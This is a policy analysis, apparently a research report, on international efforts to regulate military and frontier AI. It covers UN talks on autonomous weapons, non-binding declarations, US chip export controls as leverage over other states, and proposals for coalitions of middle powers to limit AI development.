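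A stand-alone process would copy Ottawa and Oslo. The organisers could require participants to endorse the aim of a binding treaty before they get a vote, which would keep out states that only want to slow the talks. Around 100 countries favour binding rules within a short timeframe, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The Oslo process started with fewer than half as many. The supporters lack a government willing to host the talks, pay for them and tolerate its allies' irritation.

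The new mandate makes such a government harder to find. France or Germany can now answer an invitation by saying the experts should be allowed to finish in 2028. Smaller delegations may not have the staff to follow two sets of talks.

### What governments have said since

The early calls to leave the talks came mainly from outside government. Before the conference opened, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross urged Norway to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the landmine and cluster munitions bans. On the day the conference ended, Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would have to pursue rules "elsewhere". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its appeal for a binding treaty.

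Governments sounded more satisfied. The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament", though it had reason to present the conference as a success because a Swiss diplomat had presided over it. A diplomat who attended told Reuters that the military powers had imposed many obstacles, but that a protocol "remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate". Both statements support staying in the talks at least until 2028.

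Løvold would have welcomed an announcement like Norway's in 2006 but reports none from Geneva. That is weak evidence about what governments may be planning, since a potential host would want to consult its partners privately first. But while Norway could say that the CCW had refused to negotiate, a government that breaks away before 2028 will have to explain why it accepted a two-year mandate and then didn't wait for the result.

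## Declarations on responsible military AI as an alternative to prohibition

The optional guidelines that the United States proposed in Geneva in November 2026 needed the consent of every CCW member, including Russia. No state can veto a political declaration. One or more governments write a statement of what states intend to do, and others can choose to endorse it. The declaration creates no legal duty.

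Unlike a declaration, a treaty creates legal duties, and its members can formally object when one of them breaks the rules, as the Mine Ban Treaty's members did over Ukraine's suspension. A code of conduct is usually non-binding too, but it spells out behaviour in more detail, though the distinction between codes and declarations is not always clear. A state that endorses a declaration tells other governments what it will do, so they can ask about its progress, whereas a national policy involves no other government.

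Outsiders who ask states how they are carrying out a political declaration may not get an answer. In 2022 governments opened for endorsement a declaration on the use of explosive weapons in populated areas. Explosive Weapons Monitor's *EWM Briefing Papers Implementation Assessment* (2025) surveyed the 89 endorsing states about what they had done, and 32 replied. The others may be keeping their promises, but outsiders can't easily tell.

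### Ten measures

The State Department presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy on 16 February 2023, at a summit in The Hague. Other governments endorsed a revised version that November. The declaration applies to all military AI, from weapons to payroll software. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reprints the revised text with a commentary. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the declaration.

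| | What states should do | What each state decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| A | Have their armed forces adopt the principles | How and by when |
| B | Take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep use lawful | Which steps |
| C | Have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems | Who is senior and what oversight is effective |
| D | Take steps to minimise unintended bias | Which biases are intended |
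| E | Ensure that relevant personnel exercise appropriate care | What care is appropriate |
| F | Make methods, data and documentation auditable by their own defence personnel | What outsiders may see |
| G | Train the people who use systems or approve their use | How much understanding is sufficient |
| H | Give each system explicit, well-defined uses | How broad a use may be |
| I | Test systems within those uses, throughout their life | How rigorous the tests are |
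| J | Build in safeguards against failure, such as a way to deactivate the system | Which safeguards are appropriate |

Each measure describes only what states "should" do. The closest the text comes to accountability is the endorsers' promise that they "will" implement the measures and release "appropriate information" about how they do so.

The declaration prohibits no weapon and no type of target, and it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. An army could field a drone that finds and destroys vehicles without further human action and still follow all ten measures, if its lawyers had reviewed the drone, a senior official had overseen the project, and the army had tested the drone thoroughly, trained its operators and given them a way to switch it off. An army that rushed an untested drone into service would break measure I. The declaration therefore restrains careless armies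 more than careful ones, which is useful if accidents are the main concern.

The United States was mostly asking others to do what it said it already did. Measure D is based on one of the Pentagon's ethical principles, and Steene and Jenks illustrate measure C with the senior reviews that Pentagon rules already required for most autonomous weapons.

A provision in the February version called for keeping AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*. The November text has no such provision.

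### Fifty-four endorsers and a change of president

The declaration attracted little visible support at first. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), published at the end of October, reports that Washington had not yet announced any endorsers. On 1 November Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32. Within two weeks the U.S. State Department (2023) listed 45 other governments, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. China was not among them. Analysts cited by Wang, in *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, thought Beijing was more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its military options.

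By the time the endorsers held their first full meeting in March 2024, 54 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the declaration. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) reports that 46 of them attended, along with 14 observer countries. The endorsers planned three working groups, which Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States would chair. A Pentagon official said the declaration was "not just a piece of paper".

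The process stopped when the administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. That October the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI, though it had supported one in 2024. It said the new text risked "creating a global governance regime" and that settling the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle. The declaration does not make the other endorsers' promises depend on the United States, but the United States no longer convenes their working groups.

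The administration has since issued rules of its own. The White House says a presidential memorandum of June 2026 on AI in national security makes accountability a "central pillar" and keeps commanders and agency heads responsible for meeting its obligations. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) reads the memorandum and an executive order issued four days earlier as a more cautious stance. But these rules don't replace what the declaration offered other governments, because those governments have no part in them.

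### The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, known as REAIM, on responsible AI in the military domain. Each summit has produced a non-binding document.

| Summit | Document | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Over 60 | Yes | No |
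| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, later 45 | No | No |

At The Hague, governments promised little more than further talks and invited one another to write national strategies. The hosts had not invited Russia, and Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not endorse the document. The Seoul text contained 20 actions. Just Security reports that China declined to endorse it mainly because of a passage on keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons.

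Of the 85 countries at A Coruña, 50 did not sign the declaration. Its 20 principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* reports that some governments hesitated because they didn't know how relations between the United States and Europe would develop. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. If she is right, declarations are easy to sign partly because they are vague, and their sponsors will lose signatures as they add detail.

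The negotiators in Spain had already left out the hardest subject, human control over the use of nuclear weapons. A commission set up by the first summit had recommended a binding agreement on it, but RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reports that the final document does not mention this recommendation. The summit also did not announce a successor.

### China's five characteristics

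China has taken nearly the opposite approach to the United States. It has endorsed a binding instrument on autonomous weapons in principle since at least 2018, but it defines the weapons to be banned very narrowly. In a working paper for the CCW's experts, China (2022) divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones and gave the unacceptable kind five basic characteristics:

- Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive charge, and has the means, to kill.
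- Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control at any point during the task.
- Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its functions beyond what humans expect.

A weapon must have all five characteristics to count as unacceptable, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* explains. The vehicle-hunting drone would be acceptable just because its operators can switch it off. It is hard to see why any army would want a weapon that meets the definition, since nobody could stop it from attacking its own side, and the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. A ban on these terms would therefore prohibit almost nothing that anyone is likely to build. Commenting on an earlier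 Chinese paper with the same definition, Lawfare suggested that such a ban could be symbolic while implicitly legitimising other autonomous weapons.

In China's favour, the 2022 paper calls its list of characteristics non-exhaustive and requires acceptable weapons to remain reliable, manageable and lawful. But these requirements leave about as much to each army's judgement as the American declaration does.

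### Were the declarations counter-offers?

Campaigners for a treaty saw the American declaration as an attack on their work, and an official of Stop Killer Robots called it "an attempt to radically undermine" the treaty effort. Shannon Bugos, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), traced the American motive to the CCW talks, where many states wanted a binding ban and the United States did not.

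The timing gives them some support. The State Department presented the declaration a week before Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica to call for a treaty, and little more than a year after it proposed a code of conduct in the CCW. It announced the first endorsers the same autumn that a General Assembly committee first voted on autonomous weapons. However, the Dutch and South Korean hosts had set the date of the summit in The Hague, and Harris made her announcement when many AI policy documents were coming out around a British summit on AI safety.

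The declaration can also be read as compatible with a treaty, since it covers a wider subject. Most military AI is not a weapon, and much of the declaration's content comes from principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Endorsers commit to promoting the measures "without prejudice to ongoing discussions" elsewhere. Three months after presenting the declaration, the United States joined six allies in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons in the CCW. This shows that Washington wasn't using the declaration as a reason to end the talks there, though the articles mostly restated existing law and so aren't evidence that it wanted new limits.

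Good evidence of substitution would be the United States telling governments that the declaration made a treaty unnecessary, or endorsers becoming less willing to negotiate. American officials argued for non-binding measures and against a treaty, but they did not cite the declaration as a reason to refuse one in any statement reported in these accounts.

The endorsers' later behaviour suggests otherwise. In September 2025 Brazil told the CCW's experts, on behalf of 42 members, that they were ready to negotiate an instrument. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) lists the 42, who include 18 of the 45 governments that the State Department named as endorsers in November 2023. That is 40 per cent of the endorsers, compared with about a third of the CCW's members overall. A larger number, 22 of the 45, are on the list for the A Coruña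 document in *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Foreign Ministry, 2026).

These figures measure support for a binding treaty only roughly. Brazil's statement didn't say whether the instrument should be binding, and European countries are heavily represented on all three lists. Support also grew quickly, from over 40 states in favour of negotiating to over 70 during one week of the expert group's meetings in 2026, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. Still, the declaration's endorsers were no less willing than other states to join Brazil's statement, which suggests that the declaration didn't draw governments away from negotiations.

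Some governments plainly want both a declaration and a prohibition. Austria agreed to help chair a working group under the American declaration while it led the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons. Spain proposed negotiations on a binding ban before it endorsed the declaration. It joined Brazil's statement in 2025 and then hosted the A Coruña summit. Argentina's support for rules seems to have faded for reasons unrelated to the declaration. It co-sponsored a draft protocol in 2023 but abstained on the Assembly's autonomous weapons resolution in December 2025, and it was not among the declaration's endorsers named in 2023.

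Poland and Turkey are the best candidates for states that backed responsible-AI measures instead of a treaty. In December 2025 both co-sponsored the General Assembly's resolution on military AI and abstained on the one about autonomous weapons. But Poland had already joined the American draft articles in 2023, so Washington probably never had to win it away from supporting a treaty.

American conduct since 2025 also counts against the idea that the declaration was mainly a defence against a treaty. The Trump administration opposes a treaty at least as firmly as its predecessor did, so it had good reason to maintain an alternative, but it let the process lapse just as more states were asking for negotiations. It may have thought that its veto in the CCW was enough.

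The declarations could still weaken the case for a treaty by taking up diplomats' time. The UN secretary-general's 2025 report on military AI records a fear that initiatives outside the UN will fragment the work. So far, autonomous weapons have held governments' attention better than the rest of military AI. In 2024, 73 states sent the secretary-general their views on autonomous weapons, while 31 sent views on the rest of military AI in 2025. Just Security expects that any crowding out would instead come from talks on autonomous weapons, because states that take that subject to the General Assembly are unlikely to agree to a second formal process there on military AI.

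The Biden administration probably hoped that the declaration would make a treaty look less necessary. It would have had reasons to write such principles even if nobody had proposed a ban, but it might not have had reason to work so hard at collecting endorsements. There is little sign that the declaration changed any government's position on a treaty.

China's definition threatens a ban more seriously than the American declaration does, though campaigners have criticized it less. A future treaty member could endorse the American declaration without approving any weapon, because the declaration doesn't list weapons that armies may keep. China's category of acceptable weapons is much closer to such a list, which the cluster munitions protocol that failed in 2011 also contained. A CCW protocol that banned only weapons with all five characteristics in China's definition would let governments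 claim that they had outlawed killer robots.

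## Chips, computing power and models as leverage over other states

Governments could ignore the American declaration on military AI without penalty. Washington could penalize a refusal, because most countries get much of their AI from American companies. The United States and China are the leading developer states, meaning that their companies build the most capable AI systems.

A supplier has leverage over a customer that depends on it only if the customer expects to lose supplies by refusing a demand and to keep them by complying. The loss must also be worse than giving in.

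### What other countries depend on

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips used to train and run advanced AI models, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble for sovereign* (Nolan, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Epoch AI that the United States and China together control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. The estimate doesn't separate the two countries, so it doesn't show how much Washington alone could withhold.

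A country without enough chips can rent computing power through the cloud, but often from American companies. The EU relies on suppliers outside its borders for 70 per cent of its cloud computing, according to European figures that Nolan reports. Cloud computing includes ordinary storage and office software, so losing it would disrupt much more than AI.

The French company Mistral is Europe's only serious contender in building the strongest models, and its models lag behind the American ones. Models are also the fastest to cut off. A supplier can disable one within hours, whereas chips already in a foreign data centre keep working.

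### Licences for chips

Before November 2026, the United States required licences to export advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Commerce Department thought chips sent there might end up with Chinese companies.

The rule also covers rented computing power. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Russia or about 20 other countries. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chips already installed abroad can also need permission if the data centre takes on such customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets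 Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The commerce secretary can add more countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The department has also said that it could respond to governments that tolerate evasion with measures including import restrictions. So far it has directed these powers only at China's access to chips. It could also use them against a country for limiting AI, and officials could easily disguise this by citing the risk of diversion without mentioning a treaty. Brazil, for example, spoke in 2025 for the 42 states that were ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons, and its chip imports now need licences. There is no sign that Brazil's position led to the licence requirement, but an outsider would have trouble telling if it had.

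The legal basis for controlling rented computing power is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. The department had also supported a bill to give it authority over such services.

The Biden administration had tried a more systematic approach. Its January 2025 rule let 18 allies buy advanced chips largely without restriction, shut out countries under American arms embargoes and put most others in a middle tier, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025). A president could have rewarded or punished a country by moving it between tiers. But the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would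 rescind it, which it formally did in November 2026.

### Export packages and partnerships

The administration also tries to tie countries to American AI by making it attractive. Under the American AI Exports Program, groups of companies offer complete systems, from hardware to models and cybersecurity. They had submitted 78 applications by July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). Packages that the commerce secretary selects may receive federal financing and faster licence reviews. The statement puts no conditions on the buyers' own AI laws. The United States could gain leverage later, once a country's ministries and hospitals depend on a package and switching would be expensive.

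The United Arab Emirates made a larger commitment in May 2025, when its president and Trump presented plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The November 2026 rule imposed new licence terms on chips for the Emirates and exempted only transactions between preapproved entities, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes. The companies behind the campus may well be among those entities, but Washington still changed the general terms after the Emirates had committed to the project.

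Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, is a looser arrangement. Seven countries signed its declaration when it began in December 2025, and 25 governments had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). In June, 35 governments also signed a statement calling for regulation that promotes growth and investment, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", as quoted in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

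Pax Silica's members include Norway, which started the Oslo process, and Costa Rica, which spoke for the 50 states that defeated the cluster munitions protocol in 2011. Neither text legally prevents them from joining a treaty on AI. But if they joined one, American diplomats could remind them of what they had signed.

Membership doesn't seem to protect a country from American controls. Singapore and Israel were among the first seven signatories, but Singapore is now on the licence list, and Israeli chip designers can't qualify for the easier treatment that the November rule gives designers in Taiwan and many allied countries.

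### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for cyber defence. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 went back first to a group of American organisations, while Anthropic's foreign partners waited.

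The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The US government demanded nothing from foreign governments, and none of them could have restored access by changing its policies, so the cut-off was not an attempt at coercion. It still showed that the United States could cut off its closest allies' access to Fable 5 within hours. A British member of parliament complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost the model.

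The administration also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

The government never published the order, so its legal basis is unclear. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says it most likely rested on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence. it-daily's *After Claude Fable 5 Ban* traces it to a control on the most advanced models in the tiered rule of January 2025, which was still formally in force. Both could be right, since a control may rest on that law. If it-daily is right, the administration used part of a rule that it later described as never enforced. The November rule removed that control, but the department keeps its powers under the 2018 law.

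### The threat of August 2025

On 25 August 2025, Trump made the clearest public threat to use chips as leverage against other countries' laws. He put "all Countries with Digital Taxes, Legislation, Rules, or Regulations, on notice", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes on US tech*. He said that unless they removed these "discriminatory actions", he would impose large new tariffs and "institute Export restrictions on our Highly Protected Technology and Chips."

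Unlike most American lobbying over cluster munitions, this was a threat and not just a warning. Trump also demanded the repeal of existing rules, which is harder for a government to accept than a request not to pass new ones. The wording is broad enough to cover the EU's AI law. But the rest of the post, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants digital taxes on U.S. services axed worldwide*, is about digital taxes and laws on digital services and markets, and never mentions AI.

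The European Commission's spokeswoman replied the next day that the EU had a "sovereign right" to regulate economic activity on its territory, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US* (2025). At least 18 countries, including France, Britain, Italy and Spain, had digital services taxes at the time. There is no sign that Washington restricted chip exports to any of them because of these taxes, and none of the four named here is among the five countries added to the licence list in November 2026.

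Canada dropped a digital tax under American pressure to restart trade talks, according to Outlook Business' *Trump Warns Countries with Digital Taxes*. But it did so before Trump's post, and it stood to lose a trade agreement. Its retreat is evidence that trade pressure can work, but little evidence about the effect of pressure over chips.

Trump returned to digital taxes on 26 June 2026, the day after the European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU. This time he threatened a 100 per cent tariff on all goods from any country that imposed one. The passage in CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax* doesn't mention chips. He may have preferred tariffs because they raise revenue for the American government, whereas a chip ban reduces American companies' sales.

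### No known threat over an AI treaty

Neither the United States nor China is publicly known to have threatened to withhold chips, computing power or models from a country for joining a treaty that limits AI. This is weak evidence that they wouldn't, because no such treaty exists yet and a government could make the threat in private.

The nearest case is a draft State Department letter that Reuters saw in August 2026, described in The Indian Express' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race with*. The draft, addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI opportunity statement, said they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." An American official said countries would have to choose between the American partnership and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had founded in July. Representatives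 of 29 countries signed its founding agreement, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both.

China's organisation exists to promote cooperation on AI, and joining it doesn't oblige a country to limit anything. The penalty in the draft, exclusion from a non-binding partnership and its investment projects, was also mild. Reuters could not establish when or in what form the State Department would send the letter. But the phrase about conflicting expectations could just as easily cover an AI-limit coalition, a group of states that agrees on binding limits on AI whether or not the leading developers join.

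### Supply-chain states could answer in kind

A few potential members of such a coalition supply things the American AI industry can't do without. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures the chips, South Korean companies make most of the fast memory they need, and Japanese companies supply many of the materials. All four were among the 18 favoured allies in the tiered rule. Their importance to the supply chain may have been one reason, though the list also included Ireland and New Zealand.

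China used this kind of power in 2025, when it answered Trump's tariffs by restricting exports of critical minerals, of which it is by far the largest supplier. The four allies would find it much harder to do the same. If the Netherlands stopped ASML's exports, it would hurt its own largest technology company and TSMC before it hurt Washington. ASML's machines also contain American parts. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* adds that Europe's lack of a coherent semiconductor policy weakens its bargaining power. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also depend on the United States for their defence.

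The main effect of these positions is probably to make a complete cut-off of the four countries unlikely. They would do little to protect Austria or Costa Rica unless the Dutch or the Koreans were willing to take risks for another country.

### Alternatives and lost sales

Chinese companies publish many of their models as open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Neither Washington nor the developer can switch off a downloaded copy. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, one of these models, could identify the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had in the Amazon report. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its model was not uniquely dangerous, and the test covered only a few tasks. Still, the result suggests that a country that lost access to the best American models could replace some of what they do.

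A country would still need chips to run these models, and future versions may not be available. Beijing is considering restrictions on foreign access to some of its leading models, so a government that switched suppliers might only exchange one dependence for another.

Refusing a licence also means losing a sale. According to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025), Nvidia called the tiered rule "unprecedented and misguided" and warned that it would squander America's technological advantage. Nvidia was defending its revenue, but the government has a similar problem because it is promoting American AI abroad while reserving the right to cut buyers off.

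The June cut-off made this conflict obvious. French politicians talked about a country that others could unplug, and a German member of the European Parliament proposed pooling computing power with countries such as Canada and Australia. Earlier that month the European Commission had proposed a package to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The Commission estimates that the whole package needs €422 billion of investment, but does not say exactly who will pay. Only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control, so the package may reduce dependence less than might be expected from its size. More data centres would also do little to reduce dependence if they were full of American chips.

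### Denying AI to a state that wants less of it

A coalition to limit AI would want less of some kinds of AI, so threatening to withhold autonomous drones from a government that is about to ban them would achieve nothing. If the treaty limited the training of very powerful models, refusing chips to its members would help enforce it, though companies could train the same models elsewhere.

But few governments want less AI overall. A country could support a ban on autonomous weapons and still want chips for its universities and models for its hospitals. A threat to withhold chips and models is therefore weak if it covers only what the treaty restricts. It can be strong if it extends to everything else, since ministers may find it harder to defend a weapons treaty that makes hospital software worse, but a broad threat also costs more to carry out.

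### Finland after one year and after five

Finland shows how the losses would change over time. It was on the tiered rule's list of favoured allies and has a large American investment at stake, though it isn't an obvious early member of an AI-limit coalition, having just left the Mine Ban Treaty. Google plans to spend €13 billion there in 2027 and 2028 on data centres at four sites. It has also agreed to buy electricity from the Loviisa nuclear plant, which will help extend the plant's life. These details come from Freedom Bunker's *In Massive Blow To Google, Trump Threatens “Tremendous Tax” On Companies That* (2026), a repost of another site's article, though TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* confirms the approximate size of the plan.

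Suppose that Finland joined a treaty limiting AI in January 2027, that Washington stopped all exports of advanced chips and models to it, and that Google cancelled its plan. Suppose also, using invented rates, that Finland starts with 100 units of computing power that would otherwise have grown by 50 per cent a year. Without new chips, a fifth of the remaining stock wears out or becomes useless each year.

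| | After one year | After five years | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest models | Lost within hours | Still missing, along with later versions | Older, European or Chinese models |
| Computing power in Finland | 80 units instead of 150 | 33 units instead of 759 | Capacity rented elsewhere in Europe |
| Google's investment | About €6.5 billion of spending | €13 billion, plus any later expansion | Other investors, probably on a smaller scale |

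In the first year, losing the models would do the most immediate damage, as it did in June 2026, but most organisations could switch to slightly weaker ones. The lost investment would be large relative to Finland's economy of roughly €280 billion a year, but much of the money would have been spent on imported equipment, so Finland would mainly lose construction work, electricity sales and tax revenue.

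After five years the shortage of chips would be the larger problem. Finland would have about 4 per cent of the computing power it could have expected, and its researchers and companies might have moved away. Finland could avoid much of this by renting capacity in Sweden or Germany. To prevent that, Washington would have to restrict the sale of computing power to Finnish companies everywhere, as it now does with Chinese ones. Washington would then be policing data centres across the EU to punish one small ally, and other European governments would have good reason to resist.

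Trump has also weakened the threat to Google's investment as leverage over Finland. He complained about the Finnish plan in September 2026, and on 20 November he said he would put a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, as Gulf News' *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on US companies building data centres overseas* reports. He had no worked-out policy, and said his aim was to keep the computing power from China. But Finland has less reason to stay out of a treaty if it might lose the investment anyway. Finland has also shown that it will enforce its own rules even when this delays the project. Its authorities suspended work at two of the four sites within a month of Google's announcement, because the company's contractors had cleared more than 300 hectares of forest without an environmental assessment.

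## What the weapons cases imply for a coalition to limit AI

No treaty like the one in the Finnish example exists, but campaigners who want one already point to the weapons bans. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society run, cites the landmine and nuclear treaties as evidence that middle powers can write binding rules "even when the largest military powers refuse to join". Put as an argument, the precedent looks like this:

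1. Small and middle-sized states have banned weapons without the major powers.
2. Those bans restrained even the powers that stayed out.
3. AI resembles those weapons in the ways that made this possible.
4. So a similar coalition could limit AI without the United States and China.

The claim about past treaties is clearly true, but the claim about restraint is only partly true. American forces had almost stopped using mines and cluster munitions before they had a policy against either, and nuclear arsenals are growing. However, the argument depends mostly on how closely a coalition to limit AI would resemble the weapons bans.

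### How far AI resembles a banned weapon

How well the weapons precedent fits depends on what the treaty would limit. The campaign separates red lines on uses, such as generating sexual images of children, from red lines on what systems can do, such as copying themselves without permission. A ban on a use fits the precedent fairly well. Many governments and companies could build or buy a system capable of the banned use, so most members would have something to give up, as the owners of landmines did.

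A limit on developing the most capable models looks more like the nuclear ban. A few companies train these models, nearly all of them in the United States and China. A promise from Costa Rica never to train one would change nothing. A commitment would mean more from France, which has Mistral, or from the Netherlands, which could stop selling chip-making machines.

The weapons campaigns also had survivors who could describe what had happened to them, as Soraj Ghulam Habib did to the Afghan ambassador in 2008. The harm that most worries many AI campaigners has not happened yet. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI much more capable than people at every mental task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they warn that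 such AI could permanently disempower humanity. If they are right, campaigners cannot wait for victims to make the case for limits.

A country that clears its minefields protects its own farmers whatever its neighbours do, but members of an AI treaty would get much less protection if one capable developer carried on outside it. MIRI lists several ways a country outside the treaty could even benefit from it. Its companies could undercut competitors that have to pay for compliance, and could hire researchers whose work the treaty had stopped. Members might also secretly move banned research there. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause without worldwide enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. By the same reasoning, a pause by countries that are already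 behind would gain almost no time.

Verification is harder too. Inspectors can count bombs and watch soldiers destroy them, but from outside, a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre. Scher and colleagues would monitor the chips instead. They would ban training that uses more than 10^24 calculations, require approval and monitoring above 10^22, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 5 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, the 16 would need about four years to reach the banned level and two weeks to reach the level that requires approval. The chip limit would make very large secret runs impractical but leave smaller ones fairly easy.

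A limit on AI development also requires inspectors with physical access to the chips. A coalition could arrange that in its own data centres, but not in American or Chinese ones. The precedent therefore supports a ban on particular uses of AI much better than it supports a limit on development.

### What the published proposals assume

The red lines campaign, launched in September 2025, asks governments to agree on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026, but does not endorse a particular list. Its suggested timetable was less ambitious than this demand. By the deadline, it hoped for either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement by willing states to launch them. By mid-2026 it reported six workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries. A few weeks before the deadline, there is no sign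 that any government has offered to host treaty talks.

The campaign would let willing states begin without the leading developers, but it does not explain what those states should do if the developers never join. It calls red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", which assumes that the developers will eventually join.

Scher and colleagues would instead start with the United States and China, which would lead their coalition and be the first members of its executive council. They think these two could draw or pressure nearly every other country into joining. Outsiders would lose access to chips and might face sanctions, and MIRI's *Summary* says that if other methods fail, states could carry out "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations" against facilities developing superintelligence. These measures are aimed at smaller holdouts and give little guidance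 to a coalition that the United States and China have declined to join.

Of these proposals, only *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* is designed for that situation. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider's research crossed agreed limits, members would jointly escalate from sanctions and embargoes to full economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence, arguing that sufficiently dangerous research amounts to an armed attack. Few governments are likely to accept that argument, least of all against a nuclear power. The paper also concedes that economic isolation may not stop a superpower that believes superintelligence is within reach.

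Forethought's paper on how middle powers can avoid being crushed recommends that they secure access to the best American models, build the factories and robots that advanced AI will need, and keep whatever nuclear deterrent they have. It does not recommend a ban. This is a more modest aim, and a government could pursue it alongside a ban on particular uses, but it would conflict with a trade embargo on the supplier of those models.

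### Counter-offers on frontier AI

No coalition to limit AI exists yet, so nothing the leading developer states have done is strictly a counter-strategy against one. Some of their recent actions could later serve that purpose.

The United States has rejected the most obvious forum, the United Nations. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" (AP 2026). She instead promised support for like-minded nations that want to encourage AI development, which is roughly what Pax Silica now offers.

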